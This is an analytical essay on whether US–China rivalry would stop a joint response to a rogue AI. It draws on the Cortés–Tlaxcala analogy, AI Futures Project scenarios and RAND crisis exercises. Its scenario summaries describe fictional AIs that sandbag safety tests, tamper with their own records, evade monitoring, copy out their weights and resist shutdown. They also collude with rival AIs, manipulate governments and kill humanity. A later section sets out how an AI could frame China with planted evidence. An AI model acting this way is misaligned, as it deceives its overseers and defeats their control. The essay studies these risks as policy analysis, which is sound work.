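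Shulman told Patel that all of Cortés's allies "wound up gradually being subjugated". This is true of Tlaxcala, but the process took most of a century. Tlaxcala came under the Spanish crown at once and lost much of its practical self-government only after two or three generations. A ruler who cared mainly about defeating the Aztecs and preserving the position of noble families could have thought for decades that the alliance had succeeded. Commoners, who had no say in it, had much less reason to think so.

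### Kokotajlo's precedents for AI takeover

Shulman credited the comparison to an OpenAI employee, almost certainly the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) added two other conquests. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand men.

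In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a June 2020 talk, Kokotajlo argues that an AI would not need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over. The conquistadors had better weapons, but not overwhelmingly better ones. He attributes the rest of their success to strategic and diplomatic skill, which he thinks they owed to experience with earlier conquests. By his figures, about 1,000 Spaniards fought alongside 80,000 to 200,000 native allies at the siege of Tenochtitlan. He describes takeover as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings allies for the next battle. An AI could similarly start as an adviser to one human faction and end up ruling through it.

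Readers of the post, including Matthew Barnett, objected that Kokotajlo had underrated disease. Smallpox killed Cuitláhuac and many of his subjects before the siege, so Cortés might have failed without it. Kokotajlo at first limited his claim to "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew the limit after reading three histories. He also points out that plague played no part in Afonso's success. The order of events matters more for judging whether a state would side with an outsider. Tlaxcala made its alliance a year before the epidemic and renewed it before the disease had done most of its damage. Smallpox therefore doesn't explain why Tlaxcala entered the alliance, though it may help explain why the alliance won.

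Kokotajlo also says the conquests more or less succeeded without support from home. This is true of official support, since the governor of Cuba sent the second expedition to stop Cortés. But Cortés defeated that expedition and took in the survivors, and HistoryNet estimates that further landings multiplied the number of Spaniards perhaps eightfold. For an AI, the equivalent of these reinforcements would be extra copies of itself.

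Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* rejects the story that Cortés and 500 Spaniards toppled the Aztec empire, because it leaves out the tens of thousands of native people who did much of the work of defeating it. Hassig similarly argues that local rulers used the Spaniards in their own older conflicts. These accounts weaken the case that a small force can conquer through superior cunning, but they make the precedent more troubling for US–China rivalry, because Cortés did not have to trick Tlaxcala into wanting the Aztecs' defeat. An AI might likewise need little persuasive skill to win over a government that already wanted what it offered.

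Finally, Kokotajlo may have chosen his examples because they succeeded. He replies that three such conquests from one small region in one short period can hardly be a coincidence. But he found Afonso by looking for another success, so that example doesn't show how many attempts failed. When someone asked about failures after his talk, he mentioned perhaps six to a dozen expeditions that had wandered around the Americas and starved, and said he did not know the full number for the rest of the world. Cortés would also have failed if Tlaxcala's council had decided differently.

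The same problem affects Tlaxcala as an example. Many cities stayed loyal to Tenochtitlan, some tried to remain neutral, and others joined Cortés and later left. After the Aztecs captured 68 Spaniards in June 1521, many of Cortés's allies went home. The conquest therefore shows that a threatened state may accept an outsider's help, but not that most would. Unfortunately, the outsider may need only one or two important states to accept.

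### How far the analogy goes

Tlaxcala's behaviour supports the claim that a state judges a dangerous ally by comparing it with the enemy it already has. It also shows that a faction inside a government can favour an outsider partly because its domestic opponents do not.

But neither the United States nor China is in Tlaxcala's position. China is behind in AI, but it has nuclear weapons and is not under a blockade like the one that cut off Tlaxcala's salt. A weak, isolated state that expected to be conquered would be a closer match. Refusing to ally with a rogue AI could also achieve more than refusing to ally with Cortés. Killing Cortés would have left Spain and its ships untouched, but a joint response that shut down every copy of a rogue AI would end that threat, at least until someone built another.

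An AI's host could get worse terms after victory than Tlaxcala did. The Spaniards wanted labour and tribute, so they had a reason to keep their subjects alive and leave local nobles in office. Tlaxcala could also appeal to the Spanish king against the settlers. An AI with its own factories might not need human workers, and its host would have no higher authority to petition.

Modern governments also know how the conquest ended, which the Tlaxcalans could not have known. This should make them more suspicious of a rogue AI's promises and more concerned about what it will want once the common enemy is gone. They may still side with it if they fear their rival more. By 1520 the Tlaxcalans had seen Cortés mutilate their own people and massacre the nobles of Cholula, and they still chose him over the Aztecs.

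## Two scenarios in which misaligned AIs exploit the rivalry

Cortés exploited a war that had begun long before he arrived. No AI has been in his position, so the closest examples are fictional. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that Kokotajlo runs, has published two detailed scenarios in which misaligned AIs exploit the rivalry between the United States and China.

Forecasters wrote both scenarios to make their assumptions explicit. A story has to specify who decides what and why, so readers can identify the steps they doubt. The scenarios show how a mechanism could work, but they don't show that it will.

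### The race ending of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* (2025) by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and started over many times until they found the story plausible. The story has two endings, which branch from a single vote. They wrote the race ending first.

By September 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has an AI, Agent-4, that is better at AI research than any human. The leading Chinese developer, DeepCent, has stolen an earlier OpenBrain model, but China has 10% of the world's computing power for AI, while American companies have 70%. Agent-4 is misaligned because its training rewarded success at tasks, and honesty only where someone could check it. It plans to pass its own goals on to its successor instead of the ones OpenBrain wrote down.

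OpenBrain's researchers become suspicious because Agent-4 gets better at some safety tasks when they add random noise to it, as if it had been doing them badly on purpose. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. A whistleblower gives the researchers' memo to the New York Times, and European leaders hold summits demanding a pause, which China and Russia support.

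A committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The worried researchers want to stop. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind, so slowing down would sacrifice the American lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, with quick fixes that remove the warning signs without solving the problem.

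In November, OpenBrain starts using Agent-5, which Agent-4 has secretly designed to serve Agent-4. DeepCent is three months behind. China's leader fears that the United States could soon use AI to overthrow his government, and Chinese safety researchers have shown him frightening evidence of misalignment. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees.

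In one scenario, the committee refuses to slow down because China is so close. In the other, the president refuses because China is falling behind. If a small lead is too fragile to risk and a larger one is too valuable to give up, the leading state may not want to stop, whatever the size of its lead.

Agent-5 then becomes a trusted adviser to cabinet officials, members of Congress and military leaders. In 2028 it convinces the US military that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, and the generals set aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. China's AIs make the same argument in Beijing. Both countries create special economic zones in which AIs run the factories, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month.

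By this time, Agent-5 and the leading Chinese AI have secretly agreed to support each other against humans. In 2029 the two AIs propose a treaty under which both countries end the arms build-up and replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It is supposed to help both countries flourish, but it actually serves the two AIs that designed it. International monitors watch the United States and China install it.

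At first, most diseases become curable and poverty ends. Consensus-1 gets permission to expand its factories into areas where people live, and eventually the people get in its way. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them spread unnoticed, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies. By 2035, laboratories and data centres cover the Earth, and bioengineered human-like creatures sit in offices and approve of everything the AIs do.

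No government in this ending knowingly sides with a rogue AI. Agent-4 stays in its data centre because it can get what it wants from its own developer and government. AI 2027 describes an escape as possible but probably a bad strategy, because the AI might be noticed. The ending is therefore an example of states that never prepare together, rather than of the bargain that Shulman described.

The United States and China also cooperate in this scenario. They sign a treaty, verify it and keep to it, but doing so finally gives the AIs control. By then, officials on both sides depend on their AIs to tell them what an agreement will do.

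### Agent-4 looks for a host

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes two main assumptions. OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind it, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. Kokotajlo admits that the other ending of *AI 2027* was flawed because Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when humans decide to switch it off. The new scenario also assumes that AI is slightly easier to align, that the US government is somewhat more competent, and that AI persuasion matters more.

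Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to discover its plans. If it simply copied its weights to the outside world, it would have little computing power, no alibi and no powerful allies. But it does much of OpenBrain's cybersecurity work, so it lets the next Chinese attempt to steal its weights succeed and then covers the tracks, and even the hackers don't know they had help.

DeepCent gives the stolen copy to its own AI, Deep-1, to study. Deep-1 is misaligned too. It evades DeepCent's monitoring, talks to Agent-4 and agrees to work with it. With Agent-4's help, Deep-1 improves so quickly that DeepCent renames it Deep-2.

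In Washington, the president orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, an AI from a competing American company, to test each other for misalignment. Elara-3 is mostly aligned and concludes that Agent-4 is not, but Agent-4 has tampered with its own records and casts doubt on Elara-3. Government experts still judge that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned, and the president has it shut down. For the first time, the United States seriously considers a joint pause with China.

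The Chinese government studies the published test results with help from its own AI, which steers the government's experts towards doubting them. Most of the experts remain uncertain but lean towards thinking that the Americans shut Agent-4 down because it would not support American dominance. DeepCent still freezes its copies of Agent-4, because it fears sabotage and its own model is now nearly as capable. Before the freeze, Agent-4 copies itself to cryptocurrency-mining farms and small cloud providers around the world.

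On 5 November 2027, Agent-4 leaks its weights to every platform it can reach and contacts the leaders of several dozen countries. It tells them that the United States shut it down for refusing to be a tool of American dominance. It admits they have reason not to trust it completely, but says they should trust the Americans even less. It says they could watch everything it does and switch it off at any time, and warns that if they decline its offer, countries that accept will leave them behind.

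The US government responds with threats and offers:

- It threatens any government that hosts Agent-4 with public condemnation, the expulsion of its diplomats and broad trade restrictions.
- It sets aside 15% of the country's computing power for AI for governments that let American auditors search their large data centres for Agent-4. They also get access to a powerful version of Elara-3, and the United States opens its own data centres to foreign inspectors.
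- It gives its closest allies limited votes on some of the most important decisions about American AI.

America's closest allies, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Germany, France and Israel, quickly accept its offer, as do a number of other countries. More than a dozen others, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, refuse the inspections and start using Agent-4 for low-stakes tasks. They do not want to depend on the United States, which has not promised them access to its later, more capable models.

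Agent-4 then makes itself more useful by causing problems it can solve. It helps criminal groups, and some governments bring it into their police forces to fight the resulting crime. As tension with the United States grows, many governments also let it control the targeting of drones and missiles. Deep-2 gains influence over much of China's military technology, while Agent-4 helps terrorists make biological weapons. Even so, the two AIs estimate their chance of taking over at only 10%, and much of that chance depends on turning humans against each other.

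In December, Iranian drones attack a large American-owned data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Russia and China warn that further American AI progress could justify a nuclear response. Elara-3 persuades the US government to take the threats seriously, and the government destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but goes no further.

Agent-4 and Deep-2 conclude that they probably can't start a big enough war, so they offer Elara-3 a deal. They will leave Earth alone, and the three AIs will divide the rest of the universe, with 50% for Deep-2, 25% for Agent-4, and 25% for Elara-3 to use on behalf of the United States and its allies. Elara-3 reports all of this to the White House, which agrees. The other two AIs tell their governments only about the accompanying arms control treaty.

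The United States, China and a few others sign the treaty. They shut down about 90% of the world's computing power for AI until a new AI, again called Consensus-1, is ready to enforce the treaty. In the following decades, the Chinese government and other authoritarian regimes are overthrown and learn too late that their AIs had betrayed them. Humans settle part of space under a US-led world government but permanently lose three quarters of space.

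The scenario's author thinks a failed deal leading to a world war is about as plausible as the peaceful branch, which he chose largely because it was easier to model. Kokotajlo finds the sequence of upheaval and treaty "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", and suggests that the United States might instead have kept racing and won.

China never accepts Agent-4's public offer. It steals one copy, freezes it, and relies on an AI that it wrongly believes is its own. Only weaker governments without a comparable model knowingly accept the offer, and they resemble Tlaxcala more than China does. If this is realistic, a rogue AI might find governments willing to host it even without US–China rivalry. The rivalry would matter more for whether the US and China could act together against those governments.

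### Would AIs from different countries cooperate?

Both scenarios depend on a Chinese AI and an American AI preferring each other to the people who built them. Neither scenario assumes that the AIs are natural allies, since they have different goals. They cooperate because each would probably lose without the other. In the second scenario, Agent-4 faces shutdown, and Deep-1 expects American models to overtake it because the United States has far more computing power.

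These AIs have a commitment problem of their own, since each would do best to cooperate until it could seize power alone. At first, each can count on the other to cooperate because they need each other. Agent-4 is more capable, but DeepCent's staff trust Deep-1 and could switch Agent-4 off if Deep-1 asked them to.

A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that Agent-4 would probably take control of the merged group as soon as it made up a large part of the group, so Deep-1 should be much more cautious. The author replied that DeepCent's staff have the final say over which models run, and that Deep-1 is desperate. Agent-4 can also insist on full cooperation or none, since it could escape elsewhere. But the author conceded that a slower merger would be more rational and was not sure how the bargaining would turn out.

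The AIs' later solution is to design a new AI that will enforce their agreement. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain why neither side could easily cheat during the changeover. A side that broke the agreement when the new AI ran 30% of its infrastructure would have to fight that 30% as well as everything its opponent had. States could use the same method only if someone knew how to give an AI exactly the intended goals. In the race ending, misaligned AIs learn how to do this before people do.

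An AI could also gain by betraying another AI to humans. In the race ending of AI 2027, the Chinese AI recognises what Agent-5 is doing but makes a deal with it instead of warning Beijing. A warning might have made the Chinese government trust its own AI more and given China evidence to show Washington. The deal is plausible if the Chinese AI expects humans to investigate it next, but it isn't the only reasonable choice.

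In the other ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and OpenBrain builds an aligned AI. In 2028 the Chinese AI secretly admits to the American AI that it is misaligned and offers to betray China in return for a share of space. The American AI reports everything to the White House, and the two governments then sign a treaty whose real terms only the American side knows.

Washington benefits because China's AI is disloyal. It had already tried to warn the Chinese government about the AI, without success, and once it can bargain for the AI's cooperation, it has much less reason to keep trying. The argument in premises leaves out this problem of relative gains, in which a state may tolerate a misaligned AI because the AI is betraying a rival.

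### Would a government believe its rival's safety findings?

At a summit in June 2028, American diplomats warn their Chinese counterparts that China's AI is probably misaligned, and offer to prove it if they can examine its weights. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse. The Americans then offer a set of tests that China could run in its own data centres. China has older models build and run them, and the AI passes. The Americans ask whether the AI could have sabotaged the tests, since it has been in charge of security at those data centres, but the two sides make no progress.

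Each step is understandable. Handing over the weights would give the United States China's most valuable technology, and tests designed by an American AI could have a hidden purpose. American officials could try to prove their sincerity with an AI lie detector, but China would not trust one built by American AIs, and China's own AI might sabotage a Chinese one.

The disbelief is less plausible in the second scenario. By shutting down Agent-4, the United States gives up its most capable AI and falls behind China for the first time. Under Fearon's argument about signals, such a large sacrifice should be convincing. The Chinese experts' alternative explanation is that Agent-4 refused to serve American dominance, but that would also give them reason to worry about AIs that refuse orders. The scenario needs Deep-1's manipulation to make this explanation attractive.

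One reader of the second scenario doubted that the US government would destroy such a powerful weapon, and expected it to announce a shutdown but keep Agent-4 for secret cyberattacks. If Chinese officials expected the same, they would learn much less from the shutdown. They would need a way to verify that the Americans had stopped using the model.

A government can also act on a danger without believing its rival. In the second scenario, China freezes Agent-4 even though most of its experts doubt the American findings. In the race ending, Chinese researchers convince their own leader that misalignment is a real risk. These examples suggest that independent expertise in each country may help a joint response more than better diplomatic warnings would, as long as the experts don't depend on the AI under suspicion.

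A warning is easier to dismiss when the person giving it has mixed motives. In the race ending, the Chinese leader who offers a pause fears American dominance as well as misaligned AI. Suspicion also mattered in an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, where participants favoured incompatible responses to a cyberattack depending on whom they blamed.

### How persuasive would the AIs have to be?

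Kokotajlo and colleagues deliberately avoid claiming that a superintelligent AI could talk anyone into anything. They think the race ending would make sense even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. In the scenario, Agent-5 gives excellent advice, many officials already want to believe it is safe, and they have other things to worry about, such as China.

This is one of the more convincing parts of the race ending. The committee's vote and the refusal of China's offer require no superhuman persuasion, because people who want to win the race can make both decisions on their own. The later steps require more, since Agent-5 has to build a fake tool for reading its thoughts that passes every test, and two governments have to let AIs design their own replacement.

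The second scenario relies more heavily on persuasion. Deep-1 has to mislead China's experts about a finding that concerns their own safety, and Agent-4 has to win over more than a dozen governments that know it is an escaped AI. But Agent-4 doesn't need exceptional skill to make a good argument, because those governments do depend on American technology and can start by giving it small tasks, then expand its role later.

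The final treaty is harder to explain. A reader asked why other countries would sign it, since they might wonder why the United States was giving up its advantage and how anyone would enforce the terms. The author agreed that they would be suspicious, but thought they would sign because the alternatives were powerlessness or war, and because several superhumanly persuasive AIs would be urging them to. Without that persuasion, at least some governments would probably hold out.

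Other readers thought the scenario overestimated how well governments would understand the threat, or how much the public would care before it was too late. The author considered this plausible too. Poor understanding or public indifference would make a joint response less likely, but neither has much to do with rivalry, since two friendly governments could also ignore the warning.

### Military use of AI under competitive pressure

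In the race ending, Agent-5 gets more power over the US military by pointing to Chinese weapons, and China's AIs make the same kind of argument in Beijing. People can make this argument without an AI, and it can be compared with what governments have already written.

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House called on the armed forces to adopt AI aggressively to preserve America's military pre-eminence, while keeping its use secure and reliable. The Department of War went further in its January 2026 AI strategy, describing military AI as a race in which speed wins and judging that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment.

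Chinese official language is less explicit about the rival. The Communist Party's October 2025 recommendations for the next five-year plan call for unmanned and intelligent combat forces, and for ways to counter such forces, without naming the United States.

The American documents support the scenario's claim that competition can make officials accept risks from AI that they would otherwise avoid. The Chinese document shows a similar military goal, but is weaker evidence that American progress motivates it. Adopting AI quickly also falls far short of letting it run the armed forces. An AI that wanted that much control would still have to overcome commanders who want to keep their authority and a government that fears a coup.

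### The tabletop exercises

*AI 2027* is based partly on more than a dozen tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AIs. AI Futures Project's *About Us* page puts the total at over 30. Each exercise takes four hours and has 8 to 14 players. Participants have included congressional staffers, journalists and researchers at the leading AI companies.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, played the AI in one of them. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, he explains that dice decided the AI's values, which made it an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival before what was right for humanity. Each half-hour round represented a few months, during which the AI became more capable.

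The published results are general. Most runs end with superintelligence, sometimes aligned and sometimes not. Cyberattacks happen in every run, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few runs escalate to a world war. The summary omits what would be the most relevant figure here, the number of runs in which the United States and China acted together against a misaligned AI.

The starting point also favours conflict. Every run begins in the scenario's April 2027, when China has just stolen the leading American company's AI and is close behind. The runs can therefore show how a race might escalate, but not how likely the two countries are to get into one. Players also know that they are in an AI crisis exercise, which might make them more cautious or more dramatic than real officials.

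A separate game, Intelligence Rising, produced a similar pattern. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers found that governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI. This is some evidence that the fear of being left behind does not come only from the AI Futures Project's rules, although role-players in both games may share expectations about how great powers behave.

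Progress in AI since 2025 doesn't confirm the political steps either. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) judged that events were close to on track, moving at roughly 65% of the speed in *AI 2027*. This is a good reason to take the forecasts of AI capabilities seriously, but it is little evidence about whether a president would refuse a Chinese offer to pause.

The AI Futures Project has since published *AI 2040*, which it presents as a recommendation and not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence by about ten years. Companies would publish nearly all their AI research, and each country would regulate its own companies while other countries checked that it did so. Semafor reports that accelerationists have criticised the proposal because they reject the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity.

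In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo compared this kind of cooperation to that of the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials constantly planned together even though the Soviets were spying on the American atomic bomb project. The group puts the chance of such an agreement at 5–20%.

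## RAND's exercise on a cyberattack by rogue AI agents

Governments in the AI Futures Project's scenarios know which AI they are arguing about, but a real government might first have to work out that it was dealing with an AI at all. RAND, an American policy research organisation, built an exercise around this problem. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, in which American officials and analysts had to respond to a deadly cyberattack before anyone knew who was behind it.

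### How the exercise worked

The players played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet secretaries and other senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Each run took two hours and required no preparation. Players spoke for a department but did not have to imitate its current head. RAND set the scenario 12 to 18 months in the future and told players to assume that politics and technology had otherwise changed little.

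In the first turn, the players learned of a massive cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power supplies. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. Reports of similar attacks came in from around the world, and the intelligence agencies could not say who was responsible. The players discussed whom to blame, how to respond and how to prevent further attacks.

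The second turn was set a week later. By then, the government had confirmed that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were outside anyone's control, were spreading through digital systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

RAND ran the exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with different players each time.

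| Run | Current or former principals | Current or former government staff | Senior analysts | Junior analysts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 13 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

RAND counted 17 of the 50 players as current or former officials, and 11 of those 17 took part in the fourth run. That run probably came closest to a real meeting of the committee. The players in the third run were mostly junior analysts, whose views may be weak evidence of what a cabinet secretary would advise.

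### China as a suspect and as a partner

The players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they would consider it an act of war and want an assertive response that also pre-empted Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States might need a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, the United States would have to cooperate with China quickly to lock down networks before the AI spread further.

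The players saw these responses as mutually exclusive. They thought it would be very difficult to mobilise rapidly against China around Taiwan while also seeking its close cooperation against a rogue AI.

In all four runs, players said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital against the rogue AI. They wanted a back channel to Beijing on this risk, set up in advance so that both sides would already be familiar with it. Rivalry did not make these Americans reject China as a partner once they knew they faced a rogue AI, which counts against the simplest form of the claim that rivalry would prevent a joint response. But they also worried that China or another state would take advantage of the crisis, and they asked for ways to deter this, so a government that followed both pieces of advice would be asking Beijing for help while threatening it.

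The exercise had no Chinese team, so nobody had to answer the American request. Chinese officials might have asked for something in return, such as an end to export controls on chips, and the American players might then have found cooperation less attractive.

The second briefing told players that AI agents were responsible for the attack, whereas a real committee might hear that this was 70% likely and that one intelligence agency disagreed. Because the AI never communicated, the exercise could not test Shulman's argument that a government might accept the AI's help.

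Smith and colleagues drew their findings from notes of the discussions. They did not count recommendations or score outcomes, so it is unclear how many players would have mobilised against China in the first turn, or whether any of their plans would have worked. The exercise was also run only four times. A later exercise in the same series, on an AI-generated virus, had ten runs and 119 participants, according to Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*. RAND's Rich Girven says the series is meant to improve preparedness rather than predict events.

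### How a week of doubt could damage cooperation

The players said that the responses excluded each other, but the exercise did not follow what a wrong guess in the first week would do to cooperation in the second. That has to be inferred. The damage could come about as follows, with nothing worse than ordinary caution on either side:

1. American investigators find that many of the hijacked robots and drones came from Chinese factories. This is weak evidence, because a rogue AI would hijack whatever machines people had bought, but it is all they have.
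2. The president does not accuse China, but sends ships towards Taiwan in case the cyberattack is the start of an invasion.
3. China is having unexplained failures of its own. When it sees the ships, it suspects that the United States caused them, and it puts its forces on alert.
4. After a week, Washington establishes that AI agents are responsible. It asks Beijing to disconnect networks and close data centres. Beijing has to consider whether Washington is trying to blind it before a war.
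5. Beijing asks the United States to withdraw its ships first. American commanders object, because they fear that China will use the crisis to seize Taiwan.

Neither government has sided with the AI or wants anything from it, but cooperation is now harder than before the attack. The AI has also had another week to spread. If the number of data centres it was using doubled every two days, it would be using about 11 times as many by the end of the week.

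The two governments could still avoid this outcome. A government can recall its ships and explain why it sent them. Similar attacks around the world would make China a less likely culprit, especially if it could show the damage to its own systems. Chinese investigators might also have found traces of the same agents, in which case Beijing would not have to rely on Washington's word. Much depends on what the United States does before it knows who or what was behind the attack, because it could reverse a precautionary deployment within days but could not undo a retaliatory attack on Chinese power stations.

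Being able to talk during the week of doubt would help the two governments. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes a proposal by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University for a military hotline on AI incidents. A government whose AI had acted strangely could use the hotline to explain that this was a mistake, that nobody had ordered it, or that officials were still investigating. The planned incident channel might carry similar messages.

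However, a hotline is useful only if somebody answers. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University notes that Chinese officials refused American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has decided on a response, which may take days or longer. In RAND's scenario, several days of silence from Beijing could easily make China look responsible for the attack.

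Some incidents would leave governments much less than a week to respond. Jiang and Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, consider cases in which an AI interferes with a nuclear command network and the government under attack has minutes to decide whether its rival ordered the attack. Jiang also warns that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake this response for an attack and retaliate. A rogue AI could start such an exchange by provoking one side's defences, and the two states' own systems would then continue it.

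### How an AI could prolong the doubt

The agents in RAND's scenario do not try to frame anyone, but a rogue AI that gained time from the confusion might try to prolong it. It could attack the United States through servers in China, use tools that American agencies associate with Chinese hackers, and avoid Chinese targets. It could also plant evidence for Chinese investigators that pointed to the United States.

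This would be a wedge strategy, but a different kind from the selective accommodation that Crawford considers most effective. The AI would not have to offer either government anything, keep a promise or even reveal that it existed. Because it would exploit existing suspicion, it would need less skill than an AI that had to persuade a government to shelter it.

Planted evidence is a problem even for careful investigators. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American officials think China and a rogue AI are equally likely to be responsible for an attack. They then find code that Chinese hackers have used before. A Chinese attack would leave such code 30% of the time. If the officials assume that a rogue AI would leave it only 5% of the time, they should now be 86% confident that China did it. But if the AI is trying to frame China and would leave the code 60% of the time, the code is evidence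 against Chinese involvement, and their confidence should fall from 50% to 33%.

Officials who had never considered that an AI might frame China would therefore wrongly blame China, even after good forensic work. Once they considered the possibility, they might not be able to reach any conclusion, because almost any clue could have been planted. Better evidence would come from the AI itself, for example a captured copy whose behaviour they could study.

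The players in RAND's exercise wanted the ability to capture and analyse AI models quickly. They noted that most people with the necessary skills work for private companies, and that the government would depend on the owners of affected networks for information. Players in one run added that the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. If so, even a sincere message from Beijing might arrive late or altered, and Washington would need a way to confirm it was genuine.

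AI has already produced false evidence against China without going rogue. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. It stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had generated it with a large language model, according to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026), and the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026) reports that officials found the error shortly before the planned operation.

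The checks worked in this case, but only just in time. The mistake was also an accident, and an AI that could tamper with analysts' tools might produce a false report that was harder to disprove. The deception would be most likely to work if the report confirmed what the military already suspected of China.

A week might also be too short an estimate because the company that built the AI could know what had happened and fail to tell anyone. In June 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the Australian government learned of such breaches almost three months after they occurred. OpenAI admitted that it should have notified the government sooner.

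The agents did not access individuals' medical records, and Australia is an American ally, so the delay caused embarrassment rather than a security crisis. If the portal had belonged to the Chinese government, Beijing might have spent those three months assuming that an American intelligence agency had broken in, which would have made an American company's explanation much harder to believe.

### Measures that do not depend on attribution

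The players also looked for "no-regret" measures, which would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

These measures could reduce the damage from a week of doubt, because the government could take them without treating China as an enemy. Players said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive and preventive action. A president who can point to isolated data centres and safer power stations might find it politically easier to wait for better evidence.

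It is less clear that the United States could carry out these measures. The players did not know which systems were most vulnerable, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical infrastructure sectors. They thought the government was poorly equipped to shut down robots and similar machines. It would need help from the companies that make and operate them, including foreign ones, since many robots may be imports. Some players suggested physical shutdown switches, because an AI that had taken over a machine might ignore a command sent over the network. Others raised concerns about security and civil rights.

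Even a measure that the United States does not expect to regret might worry China. China could see a sudden effort to protect American military communications as preparation for an attack, particularly if troops were moving at the same time. The United States could reduce this risk by telling China what it was doing and suggesting that China do the same, so that both countries could start containing the AI before they agreed that it existed.

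But no-regret measures in the United States would not remove the AI from machines elsewhere, so the players considered counterattacks ranging from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

### Countermeasures that need foreign consent

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a separate study by one of Smith's co-authors, examines some of the most extreme options: nuclear explosions in space, a global Internet shutdown, and AI programs that would fight the rogue AI. Vermeer chose these options because the United States might be able to use them alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect, but most would need other countries' help, or at least their restraint.

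A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the ground creates an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics below. The pulse is strong only over about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take roughly 150 explosions to cover a tenth of the world's land. Data centres might still survive, because a windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse about tenfold. The explosions might also destroy power grids that people would need to keep fighting the AI.

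Other nuclear states would also have to hold their fire. Vermeer warns that the explosions would look exactly like a pre-emptive nuclear strike unless the United States had credibly signalled its intentions to other countries. The United States could launch the warheads without China's permission, but China would have to believe an extraordinary explanation for them. If China trusted the United States that much, it would probably also agree to switch off the affected data centres, which would be far less destructive.

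An Internet shutdown would slow the AI's spread and make it harder for its copies to coordinate. One way to do this is for the companies that run the Internet's backbone to withdraw the routes along which data travels. For this to work, the United States would have to control nearly all of these companies at once, and most of them are probably based abroad.

The United States would need less foreign help to shut down the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organisations that operate its root servers have their headquarters on American territory, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so China would have no veto. However, stored copies of the addresses would keep many lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly, since the system exists mainly for the convenience of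 people.

Physically disconnecting the Internet would be more effective. Networks meet at more than 1,000 exchange points, and there are more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the largest 10 to 20 exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But Vermeer thinks a more complete disconnection would require near-unanimous international agreement and thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and that some traffic would still get through on private lines and satellites. Any shutdown would only contain the AI. People would then have to remove it from the machines it had infected and coordinate this work without the Internet.

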